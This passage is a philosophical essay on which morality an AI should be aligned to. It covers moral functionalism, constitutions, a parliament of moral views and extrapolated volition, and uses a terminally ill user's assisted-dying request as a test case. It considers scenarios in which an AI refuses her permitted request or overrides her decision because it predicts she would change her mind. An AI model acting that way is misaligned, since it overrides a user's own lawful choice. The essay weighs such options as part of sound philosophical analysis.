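Robinson's explanation, called ethical quasi-relativism, draws on Michael Dummett's idea that understanding a concept involves knowing both when it applies and what follows from applying it. To understand winning at chess, for example, one must know which positions count as wins and also that players are trying to win. Likewise, when Ann judges that an act is wrong, she tends to oppose it, resent it and support laws against it. Ben responds the same way to acts he judges wrong, although they are different acts. Their concepts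 have the same role in guiding action, but where they conflict, they can't both prevail. A hospital, for instance, can have only one policy on euthanasia. Robinson calls this a quasi-disagreement. It is more than a misunderstanding, but Ann and Ben don't contradict each other, and no neutral standpoint shows which of them is right.

Quasi-relativism doesn't need a hidden moral substance to explain why moral argument persists. It also suggests translating a foreign word as "right" when judging an act to be right has much the same consequences in both communities and the two words don't apply to wildly different acts. Robinson admits to having no full account of how far the acts may differ before a concept stops being a moral one. But quasi-relativism requires Ann to give up the idea that she could be right, and Ben wrong, from a standpoint that isn't already hers. Many people would find this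 hard to accept about euthanasia, and even harder to accept about slavery.

Jackson can't simply use Robinson's explanation, because two concepts can have the same consequences and still refer to different properties. Robinson makes a related criticism of the output clauses. People who think someone is dangerous will be cautious whether or not that person is, so their caution doesn't show who is dangerous. Similarly, the effects of moral judgments on conduct may help identify which word means "right" without showing which acts are right.

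### What two perfect learners would leave open

Suppose researchers train one AI system on verdicts from Earth and another on verdicts from Moral Twin Earth. The planets judge the same 1,000 acts and agree about 950 of them. Each system learns to predict its own planet's verdicts perfectly, even on new acts. At least four accounts of the word "obligatory" are consistent with this result. The table shows how many mistakes each planet makes about the 50 disputed acts under each account. The figures in the third row are invented.

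| Account | Mistakes on Earth | Mistakes on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Both words refer to one property, and Earth's theory describes it correctly | 0 | 50 |
| Both words refer to one property, and Moral Twin Earth's theory describes it correctly | 50 | 0 |
| Both words refer to one property, and neither theory describes it quite correctly | 20 | 30 |
| The words refer to different properties, and each theory describes its own correctly | 0 | 0 |

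All four accounts predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts would not help to choose between them. The earlier example of one act described in two ways showed that verdicts can leave open which people are mistaken, and this example shows that they can also leave open whether anyone is mistaken.

This problem could also arise on Earth if researchers trained separate systems on verdicts from two countries that give different weight to youth, or from two groups of neighbours who disagree about euthanasia.

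Researchers could learn a little more by explaining to people from both communities exactly how their uses of the word differ, and seeing whether they stop arguing. If they did, as people do about sofas, the words would probably refer to different properties. If they carried on, they might be talking about one property, or they might be having one of Robinson's quasi-disagreements. Records of how people argue can't easily separate the last two possibilities, since the argument would continue in either case.

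Jackson's fallback is that "right" can mean right for a particular moral community. Someone who accepts this could say that both systems have succeeded, because each has learned what its own community's theory implies, though each theory would still have to mature. This may be good enough for a system whose actions affect only one community. But like Clarke-Doane's visitor, a system that serves both could learn both meanings perfectly and still need another basis for deciding how to act in the 50 disputed cases.

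### Pointing an AI at a concept it has already learned

*Constitutional AI Alignment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a language model trained on tens of trillions of words and word fragments already understands human morality in all its complexity. If so, it may be unnecessary to train a system on labelled verdicts, and designers don't have to write the moral theory down. They need only a "verbal pointer", a fairly short description that picks out the right part of what the model has learned. This is a response to Yudkowsky's warning that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, since a short wish could rely on the morality already in the model.

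The proposal has some support from practice. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave. According to the post, even the instruction "Be as harmless and ethical as possible" worked surprisingly well in Anthropic's early research, though the current constitution is about 22,000 words long.

The idea fits moral functionalism well. If "ethical" gets its meaning from its place in a network of beliefs, and a model has absorbed that network, the word should be enough to make the model draw on it. But the post also notes that models have learned "many different cultural versions" of human morality, and that what they learned is inconsistent in places. So it isn't clear what "ethical" would pick out.

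In an instruction to a model, the word "ethical" might refer to whatever people most often call ethical in the training text. That would give more weight to communities that publish more, again without an argument for the weighting. It might instead refer to what whoever wrote the instruction means by the word, and so to the theory held in that person's community. Or, if moral words have an anchor or a magnet, it might refer to a property that the whole of the training text describes imperfectly. What the model has learned would then be evidence about the property, not a definition of it. The difference hardly matters for the 950 acts on which everyone agrees. For the other 50, a model trained on the literature of both planets would have learned two concepts, and the instruction to do what is obligatory would not specify which to use.

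An example that Robinson takes from *Huckleberry Finn* shows that even one person's moral words can conflict with his sympathies and conduct. Huck helps Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and says afterwards that he knew very well he had done wrong. He uses "wrong" as his neighbours do, and they approve of slavery. But he did what he felt was right, though neither he nor his neighbours would have called it that. Someone who identified Huck's concept of right and wrong from his words would arrive at his neighbours' morality, but his sympathies and conduct would lead to a better one. A good language model can explain the difference between the two, but its designers still have to specify which one they want.

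A longer description can rule out some interpretations. Designers could ask for what people would call ethical after full and fair reflection, which is close to asking for mature folk morality. The training text doesn't contain the result of that reflection, because nobody has finished it. The model would have to work out where reflection leads, using its own understanding of "full" and "fair", and these words raise the same question as "ethical" did. The post notes that when a constitution contains contradictions, a capable model will have some freedom in resolving them. It will have similar freedom when a phrase has several reasonable interpretations.

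Researchers can test how much this matters for a given model by replacing "ethical" with "morally right" or "what a good person would do", translating the instruction into Croatian or Chinese, and comparing the model's verdicts on cases that divide people. If the verdicts changed, the phrases would refer to different things. If they stayed the same, the model would have one stable concept for all of them. That would make its behaviour easier to predict, but a model trained only on the writings of Moral Twin Earth could be just as consistent.

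## Should an AI be given folk morality, and what else could it be given?

Suppose that researchers had recovered mature folk morality, that everyone would eventually accept it, and that nobody doubted what "right" refers to. The researchers could then build a system that did whatever was right in this sense, but it would still be worth asking whether they should.

### Would the theory settle what an AI should do?

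*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that data about people can't by themselves settle which morality an AI should be given. We can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. Before an AI learns from people, someone also has to make moral decisions about whose conduct it should learn from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical.

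A moral functionalist can agree that present opinion may be mistaken, since mature folk morality is supposed to correct it. But the functionalist will say that once we have the mature theory, no further moral question remains. If "right" means whatever fills a certain role in that theory, then asking whether it is right to do what fills the role is like asking whether right acts are right.

The question may still feel open. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, defends a similar theory against this worry. It argues that people may need a long time and many arguments to see that goodness is the same thing as the outcome of a certain kind of reflection, so the question can feel open even if the answer is yes.

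Clarke-Doane would accept the definition but deny that it settles what to do. Someone might reply that knowing what we ought to do just is knowing what to do. If this reply states a fact about "ought", people on Moral Twin Earth can state a matching fact about their own word, and we still have to choose which word to follow. If it expresses a commitment to doing what we ought, the commitment, not the knowledge, settles what to do.

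This gap is rarely a problem for people, because they learn to care about doing right as they learn the word "right". A machine could learn the word without learning to care, so its designers have to make it care. They would have to do the same for any other target, so this is not a weakness specific to folk morality.

Gabriel has another argument, which applies even if the theory is true. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, so someone who had found the truth couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building powerful AI around that truth would impose it on people who reject it. This objection also applies to mature folk morality, because although everyone would accept it in the end, they haven't yet. A system might overrule Ann on euthanasia because it predicts that a century of debate would change her mind. Even if the prediction is correct,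 she could reasonably object to living under a view she doesn't hold.

### Morality among other values

Even a complete folk morality would cover only some of what people value. In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) criticizes the strategy of teaching AI moral values before humour, good manners, prudence and the rest. Sharadin thinks the strategy would make sense if three things were true: moral values matter more than others, methods that work for moral values will also work for others, and values mostly interact by outweighing one another.

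Sharadin doubts all three. An act might be very slightly disrespectful to someone but improve the agent's own life enormously, and it isn't obvious that morality should take priority. If a system were 99 percent accurate about both moral values and what it is reasonable to believe, and designers could improve only one, Sharadin would flip a coin. The methods may not transfer to other values either, because a text description can convey that an act was cruel but perhaps not how good a piece of chocolate tastes. Finally, a joke at someone's expense can be funnier if its target is a terrible person. The moral fact changes how funny the joke is rather than competing with its funniness, so a system may be unable to learn about either kind of value alone.

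The coin flip is the least convincing part, since designers usually know something about which mistakes would cause more harm. The joke is more convincing, though Sharadin argues only that philosophers take this view of value seriously, not that it is true. The criticism fits Delphi, whose special training was in social and moral judgments, better than it fits a general language model, which also learns from comedy and restaurant reviews.

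Sharadin concludes that developers must either decide how a system should trade off different values, and explain their decision, or leave the choice to users. Otherwise, a system could correctly identify a joke as funny, hurtful and politically useful, and still have no way to determine whether to tell it. Folk morality would help with some of these trade-offs, because it includes views about how much morality can demand of a person, but it probably doesn't include a view about how much cruelty is acceptable in a funny joke.

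### Seven other targets

If mature folk morality turned out to be several theories, or one theory with large gaps, designers would need something else to aim at.

| Target | Data it needs | What happens where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core only | Moral judgments from as many societies as possible | The AI has no instruction |
| Evolved values | Psychological and genetic studies | The AI has no instruction, unless the difference is itself an adaptation |
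| One morality per community | Judgments sorted by community | Each community gets its own answer |
| Fair principles | Evidence of what people with different morals could endorse | People look for rules that both sides can accept |
| Role-based norms | Standards for a good assistant, driver and so on | People negotiate standards, or use separate systems |
| Parliament of moral views | The main views, their support, and what matters most to each | Representatives of the views bargain |
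| Extrapolated volition | Detailed models of people's minds | The AI acts only where people's idealized wishes agree |

### A shared core, or one morality for each community

Gabriel suggests that human rights could be a shared core. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they think rights promote welfare, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. It doesn't require people to agree on a whole moral theory, so it avoids the objection that they never would.

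However, the core gives little guidance. Gabriel observes that rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only some acts, while rights to goods such as health care would give an AI more to aim at but have less support. People may also agree less than they appear to. In a 2019 review, Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

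Some people who work on AI alignment would look for the core in evolutionary psychology. They would define human values as the moral intuitions that nearly everyone has because humans share an evolved psychology. The definition could also include some differences between people. For example, if growing up in a dangerous society reliably led people to value social cohesion over individual freedom, an AI could learn that rule. This approach gives researchers hypotheses to test and relies less on what people say in surveys.

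But evolution also gave people a desire for status and a tendency to favour their own group. Defenders of the proposal can reply that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their values and change those that no longer serve them. The AI would then have to predict where reflection leads, which is the same problem that makes mature folk morality hard to recover.

A designer could instead give each community an AI that follows its own morality. People already judge some systems by local standards. For example, American critics of algorithms that recommend whom to parole have appealed to ideas of fairness in American criminal justice. Gabriel gives three reasons why this isn't enough on its own. Some communities support oppressive practices, communities with decent but different moralities still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be as hard to divide by territory as the internet.

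Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would let communities adapt AI systems and let individual users choose what a system helps them become. They distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from guidance that experts impose. Relying on the user's consent is a good way to treat someone who wants help becoming more patient. It is less useful when one person's choice affects others, as when Sonya and Kano vote on a tax. Giving each community its own morality is also difficult in practice, because nobody can look up which moral community, in Jackson's sense, a person belongs to. Designers would probably use countries or languages instead.

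### Fair principles and norms for a role

Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs widely regard as fair. One could look for principles that people already share, or ask what they would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own place in society or moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off people most.

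Another possibility is to let people vote. Voting can give a decision legitimacy, which a good argument alone does not. But one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so the result can depend on the voting procedure.

Verdicts on cases are poor evidence of which principles are fair, because they show what people think is right, not what they could accept from someone who disagrees. Fair principles answer the objection about imposing a morality on others better than any of the targets so far. But Gabriel's approach starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a believer in caste would reject. "Fair" is also a moral word, so if moral functionalism is correct, people whose moralities would mature differently might mean different things by it. Gabriel can reply that people only need to agree on rules for AI, which is much easier than agreeing on a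 theory of fairness.

A more modest proposal is to give each AI system the standards of a particular job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers often do this already. When companies pay people to compare two answers from a chatbot, they usually ask which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which the person would like to receive, so the comparisons are evidence about what makes a good answer from an assistant.

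Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good general-purpose assistant wouldn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would leave room for people's values to change, and refuse to help them harm others.

People affected by a system would negotiate its standards. If they couldn't agree, designers could use the standards they would hypothetically have agreed on, or each side could run its own system if this did little harm to anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously affects other people, and hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

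This target avoids much of what makes folk morality difficult, because a self-driving car can follow the rules of the road without a theory of rightness. Clarke-Doane's discussion gives this target some indirect support. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good.

Nevertheless, the rule against harming others doesn't eliminate moral disagreement. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether it harms another person, so they could endorse the same rule but want an assistant to behave differently. A role can also have bad norms. An efficient clerk in a slave market might meet every standard of the job, so we need some wider morality to determine which jobs an AI should do.

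### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over what to do. A group could instead assign seats by how many of its members hold each view.

In a parliament, unlike a simple vote, delegates can concentrate their influence on the decisions they care about most. Suppose 100 delegates each have 10 points to divide among ten decisions, one of which is whether to allow factory farming. Eighty delegates mildly favour it and each put 1 point towards allowing it. The other twenty think it is an atrocity and each put 8 points towards banning it. Factory farming loses by 160 points to 80, although four-fifths of the delegates favoured it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a similar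 example, in which a small number of people who care strongly about animals could protect them without taking control of the AI.

The outcome also depends on what happens if the delegates can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, each then has a chance of becoming dictator by lottery. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who truly wants to harm others. Suppose 1 percent of delegates would create a hell for everyone else. The others rate that hell at −100, a good world at +1 and getting nothing at 0. For them, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 percent all the resources in return for a promise to do no harm.

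Designers could choose a different fallback, such as leaving things as they are, but that would favour whoever benefits from the present arrangement. A parliament therefore requires people to accept its rules, though it doesn't require them to converge. Gabriel notes a related limitation of the version for one person. People who reasonably assign different probabilities to the theories will reach different conclusions, and the method doesn't help them persuade each other.

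### Extrapolated volition

Extrapolated volition is the target most like mature folk morality. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

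Yudkowsky's proposal was for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. It would build models of people's minds and work out what they would want if they were better placed to choose. There are four main idealizations:

- *They knew more.* Fred learns which box contains the diamond.
- *They thought faster.* Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana gets the equivalent of another week to think, and finds a simpler one.
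- *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If that version of Fred would be horrified by the killing, it isn't part of his volition.
- *They had grown up farther together.* The model includes people talking to and influencing one another, as they would in real life.

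The AI would then look for wishes these idealized people agree on. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. A wish would count for less if the AI couldn't predict it reliably, if it was part of a contradiction, or if the person as they are now would find it hard to understand.

The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the results were too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

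Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it, and became unsure whether the rules about agreement belonged in the AI's starting instructions. Those instructions were only meant for finding out what people would want, and they might want different rules or no such AI at all.

Arbital's later account keeps the idea that the AI should act only where people's idealized wishes agree. If nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent that outcome and leave pizza toppings alone. If people's idealized wishes seem to agree on nothing, not even on staying alive, the designers have probably extrapolated them badly.

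Arbital names Jackson's moral functionalism as one of the closest relatives of extrapolated volition. Both theories explain how people can be wrong about morality now, and identify what is right with the outcome of better reflection. But extrapolation begins with everything a person wants, including diamonds, rather than a shared theory of right and wrong. It also gives each person their own meaning of "right", fixed by their state of mind when they use the word, so taking a pill that made someone want to commit murder would not make murder right. On Jackson's view, people mean the same thing by "right" as long as reflection would lead them to the same theory.

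The two targets also need different data. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with a complete record of someone's brain state, or at least a model of their mind. Millions of judgments about other people's conflicts would be a poor substitute. Both targets share the problem that different ways of reflecting may lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky would let people's idealized selves revise the method of extrapolation, but he acknowledges that different starting methods might lead to different final methods.

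Arbital would include everyone now alive and leave out animals and the dead, on the grounds that those included could still choose to protect or honour them. A reader objects in a comment on the page that people could argue just as well for including everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to those who have more influence now.

The page also proposes giving the project's contributors a veto, based on their own extrapolated volition, in case 90 percent of people would happily keep artificial people as slaves even after idealization. If the contributors used the veto, the AI would run the process again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. The veto makes sense if "right" has a separate meaning for each person, because the contributors can say that slavery is wrong in their sense. A functionalist who believed in one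 mature folk morality would find a veto harder to justify, because on that view the verdict of mature folk morality is correct by definition. Someone who still wanted a veto would have reason to doubt either the definition or the process that produced the verdict.

### Assisted dying under four of the targets

Dora has terminal cancer and probably a few months to live. She lives in a country where assisted dying is legal, and asks an AI system to help her fill in the application. She is thinking clearly, and nobody is pressuring her. People there have debated the subject for decades. Some agree with Ann that euthanasia is always wrong, and others agree with Ben that it is often right.

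| Target | What the AI does | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core only | It doesn't deceive or pressure Dora, but has no instruction about the form | Wider agreement about assisted dying |
| One morality per community | It helps if her community's morality permits assisted dying, and otherwise refuses | Treating her church, not her country, as her community |
| Role-based norms | It explains the procedure and alternatives such as hospice care, then helps if she still wants to apply | A new law, or new standards for assistants |
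| Extrapolated volition (Dora's own) | It helps if she would still want to die after learning the facts and thinking them through | A treatment for the symptoms she fears most |

An AI given any of these targets would probably refuse if Dora asked it to forge a doctor's signature. The targets differ over whether it should help with the form itself. An AI given only the shared core would need a default, and neither option is neutral, because refusing would give Ann what she wants and helping would give Ben what he wants.

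Targets based on Dora's own wishes can also require different actions. Suppose she hasn't heard of a new drug that would control her pain. A good assistant would tell her about it and, if she still wanted to apply, help her. An AI acting on her extrapolated volition might refuse to help because it predicts that she would change her mind after another month of thought. Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend shouldn't go this far. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a superintelligence, which could predict much better. But Dora could still object that the decision was hers, even if the prediction was more accurate.

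Extrapolating everyone's wishes would not clearly help. If Ann and Ben still disagree after idealization, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone, as it does with pizza toppings. Ben could accept that, since it leaves the choice to Dora, but Ann couldn't, because she thinks nobody should have this choice.

The targets would again call for different responses if the law changed. If Dora's country banned assisted dying, an assistant that followed agreed standards would probably explain the ban and decline to help her break it. But her own volition might be unchanged, and so might her community's morality, since a legislature can ban something that most people consider right.

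### Writing the target down

Developers can put any of these targets into a written constitution. In constitutional AI, as Laukkonen and colleagues describe it, a model criticizes its own answers against explicit principles, and developers use the results to train it. The principles can describe virtues as well as prohibitions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the method as a step toward their proposal, because it makes the standards for a good assistant explicit.

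A constitution must do more than list values to settle disagreements. Ann and Ben could both sign "Respect autonomy and protect human life," but the AI couldn't decide from that principle alone what to do with Dora's form. Developers could rank the two values, tell the AI to follow local law, or leave the decision to the user. Each option means choosing a side or a procedure, which is why Sharadin wants developers to explain how they make such choices. In 2024, Sharadin judged that Anthropic came closest to doing so but had not said exactly how it weighed truth against morality.

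Explaining a choice also doesn't give someone the right to make it. Gabriel discusses Mahendra Prasad's proposal to treat an AI's rules as a hierarchy. Developers could settle the minor rules, but the fundamental ones would need stronger approval, perhaps by a public vote. A vote on assisted dying would give Ann a better reason to accept the result than a company's preference would, and a way to try to change it, though it would not show her that she was wrong.
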